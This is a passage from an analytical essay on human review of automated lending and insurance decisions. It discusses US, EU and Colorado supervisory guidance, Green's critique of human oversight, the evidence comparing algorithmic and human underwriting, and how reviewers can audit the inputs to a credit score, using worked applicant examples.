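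A more basic problem is that SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and suggests measuring a model's importance by, for example, the size of the portfolio it affects. A wrongful refusal costs the bank only the profit on one loan, which is small compared with a portfolio. It also leaves no repayment record for outcomes analysis to use. The guidance shows how a bank can organise people to find faults in a model, but it gives them little reason to look for the faults that hurt refused applicants. That reason has to come from the bank's own objectives or from consumer and anti-discrimination law.

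State regulators have begun to cover some of what SR 26-2 leaves out. Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework* describes a September 2026 guide for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed lenders. The guide emphasizes generative and increasingly autonomous AI, and each state decides whether to use it. Under the guide, if a lender says it has no AI, examiners should consider checking its vendor and software lists before accepting that answer.

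### What insurance supervisors look for

Insurers in the EU must also follow sector rules that predate the AI Act. The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), explains to national supervisors what those rules mean for AI. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*, the opinion adds no new rules, and EIOPA will check after two years whether national supervisors are applying it in similar ways. The opinion covers systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it matters most for products such as car and home insurance.

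The opinion places human oversight alongside data governance, record-keeping, fairness, explainability and cybersecurity. DLA Piper (2025) stresses that insurers should treat these principles together, document them and apply them throughout the system's life, with clear roles and responsibilities. This fits the case for overseeing the whole system, because even a skilled overseer can't work out why premiums rose in April if the insurer has no record of which data its model used in March.

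A life insurer, whose pricing the AI Act does cover, may face two sets of rules and two supervisors. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA warned in an April 2026 letter that the Act could overlap with insurance law, and that supervision could become inconsistent if member states assign it to an authority other than the existing supervisor.

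US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026, twelve states began testing a common set of questions about AI. The NAIC working group renamed the set from "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

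Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four optional parts, which cover how many AI systems an insurer uses and where, how it governs them, the details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them. Examiners can ask whether someone independent of the developers tests a system and how the insurer finds and resolves errors. They can also ask whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system, which is useful to know if it claims its employees review the results. One weakness is that the insurer sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk.

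Version 7.0 goes further on human review. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) lists what regulators should consider:

- whether reviewers can in practice overturn a decision, change it or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the insurer's records show that they have done so
- whether reviewers are experienced and qualified enough to judge how well the tool performs
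- whether the insurer has designed the review so that oversight can work, and can prove it with figures such as how often reviewers override or escalate

The questions come with requests for documents throughout, so examiners don't have to take management's word. But version 7.0 lets regulators leave out some simpler models, including fixed formulas, because insurers already submit their rates for review. A rate filing shows what an insurer charges, but it may reveal less about whom the insurer turns away.

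The working group planned to put version 7.0 up for adoption at the NAIC's meeting on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500 still described adoption as planned on 18 November, so the text examiners eventually use may differ.

Regulators have reason to ask for documents. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said in an August talk that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). He hears this mostly in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation. This is one analyst's impression, and AM Best doesn't collect such information formally, but his tests are useful. He would ask a company for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process, and he considers a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change weak evidence.

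### Why reviewers need an organisation behind them

According to the 2025 EDPS paper, companies often make mistaken assumptions about human oversight, such as that a system will hand unusual cases to a human reviewer. A system may have no mechanism for doing so, even when it detects that its result is uncertain. In Mr Lindner's case there is no uncertainty to detect, because both of his indicators are clear and his file looks routine. To find out which unusual applicants the referral rule misses, somebody has to test it on many files.

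Another assumption is that people who are allowed to override a system will be able to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An individual adviser could do little about these problems. A lender could easily create the same conditions.

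The EDPS also rejects the idea that human oversight makes up for a poor system. A company that counts on its reviewers to catch mistakes may put off testing and improving the software. Explanations have limits too. A reviewer who read an accurate explanation of why Mr Lindner lost 82 points for his debt payments would still not learn from it that the formula leaves out the most important fact.

In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) reach a similar conclusion from data protection law. The EU has restricted fully automated decisions since its 1995 data protection directive, but that provision was easy to circumvent and authorities rarely enforced it. They think the GDPR's Article 22 has had the same problems. They argue that treating human intervention as an individual right tells us little about whether the intervention is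 meaningful. An applicant has no right to be told about the employee who looked at the score before a refusal, and so can't easily judge how careful the review was.

Lazcoz and de Hert propose treating human intervention mainly as part of a company's duty to comply with the GDPR and to be able to demonstrate that it does. The company would plan the intervention in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, and keep evaluating it there with evidence. At Ms Brandt's lender, the assessment might record how many refusals an underwriter handles in a day and how often she changes one. If she handles 200 a day and never changes any, the lender has to explain why it considers her involvement meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert would keep the individual safeguard, but they argue that intervention won't work without governance around it. Their proposal does rely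 on companies to assess themselves honestly.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns many of these ideas into specific controls. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it isn't a formal test of compliance, but private lenders can borrow from it too. Under the checklist, the people overseeing the system should have a maximum workload per shift, train on known failures, and sometimes decide cases without the system so that the organisation can see how well they do alone. They should also be able to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. The organisation should look for the underlying cause after a failure, and reconsider its oversight procedures after a software update, because old training may no longer fit.

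The checklist also recommends planting simulated errors and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. A lender could insert twenty files in which a repaid loan still appears as open, with proof of repayment among the documents. If the underwriters catch only four, the lender has evidence that its reviews often miss this kind of error, which its policy documents wouldn't show. It would need to keep the planted files from delaying real applicants.

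Override rates are hard to interpret. DLA Piper notes that almost no overrides could mean an excellent system or excessive reliance on it, while many could point to poor calibration, inadequate training or a confusing screen. The EDPS is stricter, saying that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, institutions should not put it into production until they have dealt with the risks.

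### The applicant whom monitoring misses

A lender could do all of this and still refuse Mr Lindner. Suppose its validators decide that 15 points per open loan is too many and cut the deduction to 5. The applicant who has three loans and spends 23% of her income on debt now scores 700 − 46 − 15 = 639 and gets her loan. Mr Lindner scores 700 − 82 − 15 = 603, which is still below the cut-off of 610, so the system refuses him again, a month before his payments fall. It also refuses Ms Brandt again, because her recorded figures are the same as his.

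Checking samples doesn't solve this. If a bank refuses 900 people a day and 1% of the refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses nine people a day. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. At that rate, the bank would check about one of the nine on average. Even then, it might miss the mistake, because Ms Brandt's log would show a correct calculation from the recorded data. The EDPS acknowledges in its 2025 paper that reviewers see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

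Supporters of system oversight can reply that underwriters reading all 900 files would make mistakes too, perhaps more than nine a day. They can also argue that good monitoring lets a lender use one complaint to find other refusals that may be wrong. If Ms Brandt proves that she repaid her loan, a lender that only reviews cases corrects her file, while one that looks for the cause may discover that her old bank's repayment notices never reached the bureau, and can then reopen every refusal that involved a loan from that bank. The EDPS checklist provides for this with accessible appeals and feedback into the system.

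This reply works for Ms Brandt, whose problem other people may share, but only if she complains and somebody looks at her evidence. System oversight needs some case review to supply facts that the data don't contain. The reply does much less for Mr Lindner, whose circumstances may be too rare to show up as a pattern. The AI Act gives him a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but no right to have a person decide again. For that he would need the review right in the consumer credit directive or, if the decision was solely automated, the GDPR.

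## The case for limiting human review

Not everyone accepts that a competent underwriter would do Mr Lindner no harm by opening his file, though people who want a full decision on every file and people who want better system oversight can agree on that. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't do the checking policymakers expect of them, and that pretending they can helps bad systems get adopted. Consumer lenders argue that their models are sound, and that underwriters who depart from them add cost and inconsistency and may bring discrimination back. Both arguments lead to less case review, but Green, unlike most of the lenders, also wants organisations to prove much more before they start using a system.

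### Why Green distrusts human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his criticism concerns case review and not the monitoring of whole systems.

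Green finds little evidence for any of the three approaches. As he reads the research, people often follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and explanations can make them trust the advice more even when it is wrong. His other argument, which depends less on particular experiments, is that an organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which he thinks is harder than making them.

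This argument applies less well to lending than to some government work. Banks automate largely because of volume, so an underwriter could assess Mr Lindner more accurately than the score and still cost too much to use on every application. She may also have information that the software lacks, such as his loan agreement, in which case she and the formula aren't working from the same data.

Green's other objection is that human oversight makes a doubtful system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green points out that a risk score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so courts have no reason to use a score that may never change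 a sentence. A bank has the same problem if it tells investors that its score reduces losses and tells regulators that the score is only advice.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who review its output. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a clearly incorrect match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they had chosen to use it. An underwriter who has to confirm 200 refusals a day is in a similar position to the investigators. Her name is on Ms Brandt's letter, but managers chose the formula, the cut-off and the workload.

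### Approval before use

Green doesn't propose to remove people and let algorithms run alone. He wants "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a red line, meaning that no amount of accuracy would make it acceptable. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent testing shows that the algorithm deserves trust. Green combines the two in a grid:

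| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the system, and a plan for monitoring them afterwards. The agency would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. His model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

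Green writes about governments, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private lender has no city council to approve its use of an algorithm. The fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act resembles his first stage, but the Act doesn't make a lender wait for public approval. A supervisor could demand the evidence instead, which would keep the rigour of Green's proposal but remove most of the democratic control.

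Lending's place in the grid is also unclear. Green accepts that machine learning may suit "pure prediction problems", and predicting whether someone will repay looks like one. A well-tested score would then decide most applications, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. But someone who believes in individual justice would say that lending needs much more discretion and place it one column to the right.

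When an algorithm leaves out something essential, Green's remedy is to change the algorithm, or to stop using it if nobody can change it enough. The lender that refused Mr Lindner could add the remaining term of each loan to its scorecard, but not every divorce settlement and new employment contract. On a strict reading of "essential", it would have to scrap the scorecard, and probably any replacement too. The less drastic answer is to decide that these circumstances aren't essential to a lending decision, and accept that the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid.

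### One applicant rescued, one refused

Lenders have a legal reason to fear discretion. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law, forbids disparate treatment, which means treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. To detect it, an examiner needs to compare similar applicants, and scores make them easy to find. An override is an exception to the lender's own rule, so the lender should be able to explain why it made the exception for one applicant and not for another.

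Suppose Ms Clark, who is white, and Ms Ortiz, who is Hispanic, apply to a US lender that uses the same formula as Ms Brandt's. Each earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 on three loans, so each scores 700 − 50 − 45 = 605, five points below the cut-off. Both have just signed contracts for better-paid jobs. The underwriter happens to know Ms Clark's new employer, asks to see her contract, and approves her loan. He doesn't think to ask Ms Ortiz for hers, and the lender refuses her.

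The lender now has two applicants with the same score and the same good news, and its files contain no explanation of why only one of them got a loan. Approving Ms Clark may have been an excellent decision, and the underwriter may never have thought about either woman's ethnicity. If the lender had applied the cut-off, it would have refused both women, which would have been consistent, though both refusals may have been wrong.

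If an automated system rejects 200 white and 200 Hispanic applicants who score between 560 and 609, and underwriters then approve 30 of the white applicants and 16 of the Hispanic applicants, the overrides have created a gap that the score alone would not have produced. Underwriters can create the same kind of gap by refusing applicants whom the system would accept.

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade body for consumer lenders, argues against Colorado's right to human review in its comment letter on the draft rules, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026). It says a lender can test a validated model for unequal effects and apply it consistently to similar applicants. The act calls for a reviewer who doesn't default to the system's output, which AFSA says amounts to unstructured discretion.

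That goes too far, because a reviewer can reject a score for a reason the lender has written down in advance, with documents to support it. The lender could tell its underwriters to ask everyone in the band for evidence of a change in income and to recalculate the score when they get it. Ms Clark and Ms Ortiz would then both have a chance. A second person could approve each override, and an analyst could compare the overrides by group every quarter. Green mentions written reasons, a supervisor's approval and checks for racial disparities, but he treats the first two as practices researchers still need to evaluate. Also, as the list of permitted reasons grows, it becomes a second set of rules that software could apply, and an applicant whose reason isn't on the list has the same problem Mr Lindner had.

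Regulators can also give lenders conflicting incentives. Green found guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Colorado's draft rules of August 2026, which the Colorado Department of Law (2026) has since revised, treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. AFSA reasonably objects that a reversal may only show that the system malfunctioned or that the reviewer broke the rules. A lender that aims for a certain number of overrides will satisfy one regulator and concern another. Recording good reasons for each decision should help with both.

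AFSA's argument for relying on testing would also be more persuasive if outsiders could see the tests. In the same letter, AFSA opposes both requiring developers to disclose complete test results and telling applicants their exact score and the cut-off. Its concerns about trade secrets and people gaming the model are real. But under AFSA's approach, a refused applicant would get less human review and would also have to take the lender's word that the model is fair.

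### People and algorithms compared

The strongest evidence for the lenders' case comes from car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, report an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human or algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit each and defaulted 6.8% less often than the human underwriters' loans. They also carried higher interest rates, so the profit figure doesn't show that borrowers got a better deal.

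In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This weakens the case for full human decisions, because complex files are where one would most expect human judgment to help. The underwriters also did worse around underwriting thresholds with a high potential for agency conflict, where someone involved in the loan has different interests from the lender. For example, a car dealer who needs a sale might press for an exception.

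But the experiment compared human underwriting with full automation (Jansen and colleagues, 2021 conference slides), so it doesn't test the kind of review that Colorado requires. No one reconsidered the algorithm's refusals using new evidence from the applicant. Default rates also cover only people who got loans, so they can't show how many good borrowers either method turned away. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, asked whether the results would hold in other settings.

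Khoei, in work listed for a poster session at the American Finance Association's 2026 conference, found that automated underwriting of car loans got substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, judged by later defaults. The decline was especially marked among riskier borrowers. The study estimated causal effects without a randomised experiment, using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time, and regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of a threshold. The models relied on past data, which was a poor guide to such a shock. This supports keeping experienced underwriters available, though it doesn't show that they should reconsider routine refusals in normal years.

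The evidence on discrimination comes from mortgages and is more mixed. NBER's research summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that in-person lenders refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. It estimates that discrimination by loan officers denied approval to 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applicants between 2009 and 2015, though discrimination declined over those years. Minority borrowers still paid more with algorithmic lenders, so removing the loan officer did not make lending equal.

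More recent work attributes less of the racial gap in mortgage refusals to loan officers. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on mortgage applications, including the results from automated underwriting systems. Differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remainder. The 2024 working paper version concludes that differential treatment has mattered less in recent years than earlier research suggested.

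The small average gap weakens the claim that human involvement must bring back large-scale discrimination. Overrides can still do harm, though, because a small average can hide a lender or branch with a bad record. Bhutta and colleagues also found that race-blind automated systems approved minority applicants less often, because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the property's value. A lender can therefore apply the same rules to everyone and still approve some groups much less often.

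Together, the car-loan results give lenders a good reason not to let underwriters re-estimate every applicant's risk, but no comparable reason to ignore an applicant who submits a document.

### What is commercially reasonable?

Colorado limits its review duty to what is commercially reasonable, but critics still object. Lawyers who advise financial companies, writing in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), called the review requirement "commercially unworkable and counterproductive from a fair lending standpoint". The technology trade group CCIA (2026) argued that if routine decisions trigger the same notices and review rights as serious ones, companies will have less time for the people who most need help.

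Firm numbers on cost are scarce. AFSA quotes one member that expected compliance to take four to six months and cost more than $200,000 for only ten to fifteen employment decisions a year, which is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. The estimate doesn't cover loans, and most of the money would presumably pay for setting up a process that could handle far more cases. Crenshaw complains in the US Chamber of Commerce's submission that Colorado's regulators published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs either.

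The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law listed harm, cost, feasibility and staffing, which also count under the adopted rules, as well as the type of review, whether the outcome could be reversed, how much examining the primary evidence would add, and the company's size and capacity. No single factor was decisive. Under the draft, review was presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as when a tenant loses her home. A company could rebut that presumption by showing that review was impossible or could not change the outcome. AFSA objects that it found no definition of a basic human need in Colorado law, and wants one that excludes lending. By contrast, SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, said that the draft's treatment of commercial reasonableness followed SIFMA's earlier recommendations.

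The draft's rules on human review include only one credit example, and it requires very little of the lender. A customer applies for a store card at the checkout and the system refuses her. She requests human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the minimum, then confirms the refusal. Under the draft, he does not have to look at the evidence behind the score. This seems commercially workable, but it is hard to see how it helps the customer. In Mr Lindner's case, the same review would confirm only that his score of 573 was below the minimum of 610.

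AFSA also worries that reviews would be too slow for the checkout. A store can't hold a sale open for the 45 days that the draft allowed for a review, and a favourable answer may come after the customer has paid some other way. This is a good objection to putting the refusal on hold, which the draft wanted "where possible", but a weaker one to reviewing the refusal afterwards, because the customer may still want the card. AFSA prefers later reconsideration and says that many of its members already offer it, so those lenders wouldn't have to build a review process entirely from scratch.

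Review is much cheaper if it is limited to refused applicants who ask for it. If 5% of refused applicants asked, the bank with 3,000 applications and 900 refusals a day would have 45 reviews to do. At 15 minutes each, they would take a little over 11 hours. Two underwriters could do that, while reviewing every refusal would take about 28. The 5% is a guess, and better notices would probably raise it. Reviewers who see only refusals also can't turn down somebody the system has accepted, which removes one route to discrimination. The problem of Ms Clark and Ms Ortiz remains, since one of them may ask for a review and the other may not.

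### Correcting the record without second-guessing the score

Ms Brandt needs less from a reviewer than Mr Lindner does. If somebody deletes the repaid loan, she scores 620, as Mr Lindner will once his loan ends, and the lender accepts her. With the facts corrected, the lender applies the same formula and cut-off to her as to everyone else, so nobody has to override anything.

Her case also shows the limit of the statistics on automated underwriting. A new model could halve the lender's mistakes across all applicants, a great improvement, and still refuse her because it treats her repaid loan as open. As *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) notes, landlords, insurers and employers also use credit scores, so one outdated entry could count against her several times.

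Even people who oppose human review of the score can therefore accept human review of the inputs. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law provided for this separately from human review in general. A consumer could have her data corrected and then have the company repeat the decision.

The dispute is over how a consumer proves that data is wrong. Under the draft, the consumer's word was enough if the company got the data from somebody else and had no documents to support it. AFSA points out that lenders rarely hold the documents behind a credit report entry, so a borrower could remove a genuine default by denying it. It would rather send the borrower to the credit bureau, which federal law requires to investigate disputes, or give lenders a reasonable time to investigate.

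The worry about false denials is fair. But Ms Brandt has proof of repayment, and sending her to the bureau would mean she has to get the entry corrected and then persuade the lender to look again. The lender could instead accept her documents, check them with the old bank and rerun the score. This would not help Mr Lindner, because all his entries are correct. He has to wait until his loan ends and apply again.

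## Can a reviewer find errors in inputs and indicators?

Correcting Ms Brandt's file is easy once somebody knows that she has repaid the loan on which she used to pay €416 a month. The error is harder to find, because the loan did exist and the system calculated her score correctly from the recorded data. An underwriter has to look outside the file to catch it, and if she has only a few minutes, she also has to know which entry to check first.

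### An input audit

A reviewer can check inputs and indicators in six steps. The order matters because recalculating debts is useless if the records belong to someone other than the applicant.

| Step | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm whose data it is and how old it is | Knowing how bureaus match records to people | Identity documents, the application, a dated bureau report |
| Compare each decisive input with primary evidence | Judging whether a document is genuine and settles the point | Loan agreements, bank statements, the applicant, the original lender |
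| Look for missing, duplicated and default values | Knowing what the system does with a blank | The raw inputs and the rules for filling gaps |
| Recalculate the indicators | Arithmetic for a short formula, an analyst's help for a complex model | The definition of each indicator |
| Ask whether each indicator fits this applicant | Lending or medical experience | The applicant's account of her circumstances, the model's known limitations |
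| Correct and rerun | Knowing which record feeds which indicator | Permission to change an input and run the score again |

According to Spain's AEPD, reviewers may need to know how the organisation collected the inputs, and they need software that can analyse the data in the format the system uses. A lender could easily overlook both.

Checking identity matters because a bureau file can contain somebody else's debts. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains that credit records often lack a Social Security number or contain a wrong one, so the bureaus accept a number that doesn't match if the other details match well enough. *Credit Checkup* (2024), a survey by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes files that mix up people with similar names, or people who lived at the same address at different times. An address where the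 applicant never lived can therefore mean that some of the loans aren't hers either.

All three loans on Ms Brandt's file were hers, so checking the dates is more useful than checking whose loans they are. Suppose her old bank updates open loans every month but last updated the €416 loan eleven months ago. That gap gives the underwriter a reason to check the entry, though it doesn't prove she has repaid the loan.

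An underwriter can't verify everything, so the first step should be to work out which inputs could change the decision. With three loans on file, Ms Brandt would reach 610 only if her payments were at most 22.5% of her income. Her payments are €1,066, so she would need an income of about €4,740, and a small mistake in her €2,600 salary wouldn't change the decision. Deleting a loan has a much bigger effect, because with two loans she can spend up to 30% of her income, or €780, on debt. Deleting any loan that costs at least €286 a month would therefore bring her to 610. The underwriter should skip the payslip and start with the larger loans.

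Primary evidence for the €416 loan would be a closing statement from the old bank or account statements showing a final payment. A second bureau's report is weaker evidence because both bureaus may have got the entry from the same bank. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) found this problem in US property records, where the errors of two data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, overlapped considerably. An antitrust settlement required Cotality to share data with ATTOM, which may explain some of the overlap. Credit bureaus are a different business, but they also draw on common suppliers.

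A record can match its source and still be wrong. In *Sessa v. TransUnion*, which Consumer Reports summarises, the credit bureau TransUnion had listed a car lease debt of almost $20,000 that a customer said she didn't owe. TransUnion argued that it had accurately reported what the finance company sent. A US appeals court rejected that defence in 2023 and allowed claims like hers where the disputed information is objectively and readily verifiable.

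Software can look for missing and implausible values, but it doesn't catch all of them. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) tested automatic checks on deliberately damaged data. A check that numbers fell within a valid range reacted to extreme values but hardly at all to missing values or wrong units. A check against a list of known values reacted to typing errors but couldn't detect swapped values, because those were also on the list.

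A payment of €416 would pass both checks. A life insurance applicant's weight might also pass if somebody entered 176 pounds as 176 kilograms and the insurer accepted weights up to 250 kilograms. If the applicant is 1.80 metres tall, his body mass index, an indicator that insurers calculate from height and weight, would rise from about 25 to 54. An underwriter who has the applicant's doctor's report would spot the error quickly.

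Duplicates are easier to find if the reviewer knows how lenders transfer loans. If one bank sells a loan to another and both list it, the borrower appears to owe the money twice. Default values are harder to spot because a number the system filled in looks like a reported one unless the software marks it.

Recalculating Ms Brandt's debt share takes a minute. It would catch a program that used after-tax income where the formula called for before-tax income, but it wouldn't uncover the stale loan.

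Deciding whether an indicator fits the applicant takes more judgement. Mr Lindner's 41% is correct but will soon be out of date. Another applicant may have signed jointly for a loan that her brother repays in full, so the payments count against her even though she has never made one. She would still owe the money if he stopped paying, so the lender has some reason to count them. Because the facts are right in both cases, the reviewer would have to override the score rather than correct a fact, and people who want to limit human review would not allow that.

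### One wrong record, two indicators

Suppose Ms Brandt sends in her closing statement, and the underwriter changes her monthly debt payments from €1,066 to €650. Her debt share falls to 25%, and her score rises to 700 − 50 − 45 = 605. The system refuses her again, by five points. The underwriter has corrected the payment total on her screen, but the software takes the number of open loans directly from the bureau's list, which still contains three.

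| Correction | Debt share | Open loans | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 3 | 573 | Refusal |
| Debt payments only | 25% | 3 | 605 | Refusal |
| Number of loans only | 41% | 2 | 588 | Refusal |
| Both | 25% | 2 | 620 | Acceptance |

Ms Brandt was 37 points short. Correcting the payments gives her 32 points and correcting the number of loans gives her 15, so she needs both. An underwriter who stopped at 605, after only one correction, would have read the evidence, believed it and still confirmed a wrongful refusal. Anyone reading the underwriter's notes might think the error had made no difference. The underwriter can avoid this by deleting the loan itself and letting the software recalculate everything that depends on it. In a model with two hundred indicators, nobody could trace all the effects by hand, so the lender has to provide a way to rerun the model from a corrected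 record.

The Colorado General Assembly also separated the record from the score by excluding opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations" from the right to correction. Under that right, Ms Brandt could ask for the €416 loan to be removed, but she couldn't demand a score of 620. It isn't clear whether a calculated figure such as 41% counts as data or as an evaluation, but in her case removing the loan would change it anyway.

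A reviewer who can change an input and rerun the score can also abuse that power. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied loans that depended on recorded facts alone, made by loan officers whose pay rewarded volume. The officers used repeated scoring trials to move applications over the cut-off, and the pattern also appeared when the cut-off changed. Loans with more trials were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were manipulating the inputs to get a pass. A loan officer who enters the data therefore still has discretion in the process, even without discretion over the score.

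Honest corrections can leave a very similar trail in the log. If Ms Brandt's underwriter corrects the payments first and the number of loans afterwards, the log will show scores of 573, 605 and 620, and the trials will stop as soon as she passes. The closing statement distinguishes this underwriter from one who tries different numbers until something works. A lender can require a document for every changed input, keep the old value next to the new one, and have a second person check files with several trials near the cut-off. It should also tell reviewers to correct mistakes that favour the applicant. If they look only for mistakes that hurt the applicant, scores will drift upwards even if every correction is accurate.

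### How often credit files are wrong

The most careful figures on credit-file errors date from 2012, when the FTC published a study of 1,001 randomly selected Americans. Participants reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper and disputed any potential errors that might affect their credit standing. The researchers then compared their reports and scores from before and after the disputes.

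Of the participants, 262 (26%) found at least one potentially important error, and 206 (21%) got a bureau to change a report. Scores changed for 129 (13%), and for more than half of these people the largest change was under 20 points. Fifty-two people (5%) moved into a better risk tier, which might have got them a cheaper car loan. According to the FTC's announcement of the results, about one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

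Most errors in a file therefore wouldn't change a lender's decision, which is another reason to start with the decisive inputs. But these percentages describe consumers in general. Refused applicants probably have more errors that matter, since a harmful error can be the reason for the refusal. Suppose a bank refuses 900 of its 3,000 daily applicants, and 2% of all applicants would have passed if their files had been correct. Those 60 people are all among the refused, so almost 7% of the refusals are wrong. A lender would need to know the error rate among refused applicants to plan its reviews, but the FTC didn't measure it.

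The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, thinks credit report errors are a small problem. Its *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* cites a 2011 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council, which found that errors lowered consumers' scores less than 1% of the time. Even a low rate can affect many people at a large lender, though most of them would presumably still get their loans.

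Newer figures are less informative. In October 2023, Consumer Reports surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,087 adults. Of those who had ever checked their credit report, 11% had spotted errors, including paid-off debts that the bureau still reported as outstanding, which is Ms Brandt's problem. In February 2024, the organisation asked volunteers to check their reports and answer questions. Of those who managed to get a report, 44% said they had found an error and 27% an error about debts.

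The 44% doesn't mean that credit files have become much worse since 2012. About a third of the volunteers had household incomes below $20,000, and an old address in place of the current one counted as an error. The FTC had taken complaints through a dispute to see whether a bureau agreed, but nobody did this for the volunteers. The volunteers had also just looked at their reports, whereas people in the 2023 survey may have been remembering a check from years earlier.

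Complaint numbers are even harder to use. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, reports that 5 million people complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about the three credit bureaus in 2025. The credit bureaus told ProPublica (2026) that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large number from companies that charge customers to challenge negative entries.

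In the FTC study and both surveys, consumers spotted the errors themselves. A lender's reviewer has the same report but not the consumer's memory of, for example, paying off a loan. Showing applicants the decisive inputs before refusing them could therefore be more useful than giving the file to a second employee. Applicants can be mistaken too. When the FTC's researchers later interviewed 121 people whose disputed entries had stayed on file, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct. When an applicant disputes an input, the reviewer should look for evidence.

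Even good evidence may not be enough to correct a credit bureau's file. ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She had a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible for it. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she tried again, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her.

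Sheppard's case may be extreme, but ProPublica's analysis of federal complaint data found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. The drop coincided with large cuts to the CFPB's work. Equifax, which had just agreed to reforms under a consent order, had no similar decline. Staffing is part of the difficulty. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million entries, or about 222,000 per worker. It says it has since hired more.

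A lender that sends Ms Brandt to the bureau could therefore leave her waiting a long time. If it corrects its own copy of the data instead, it should still report the mistake to the bureau, or she will have the same trouble with her next application.

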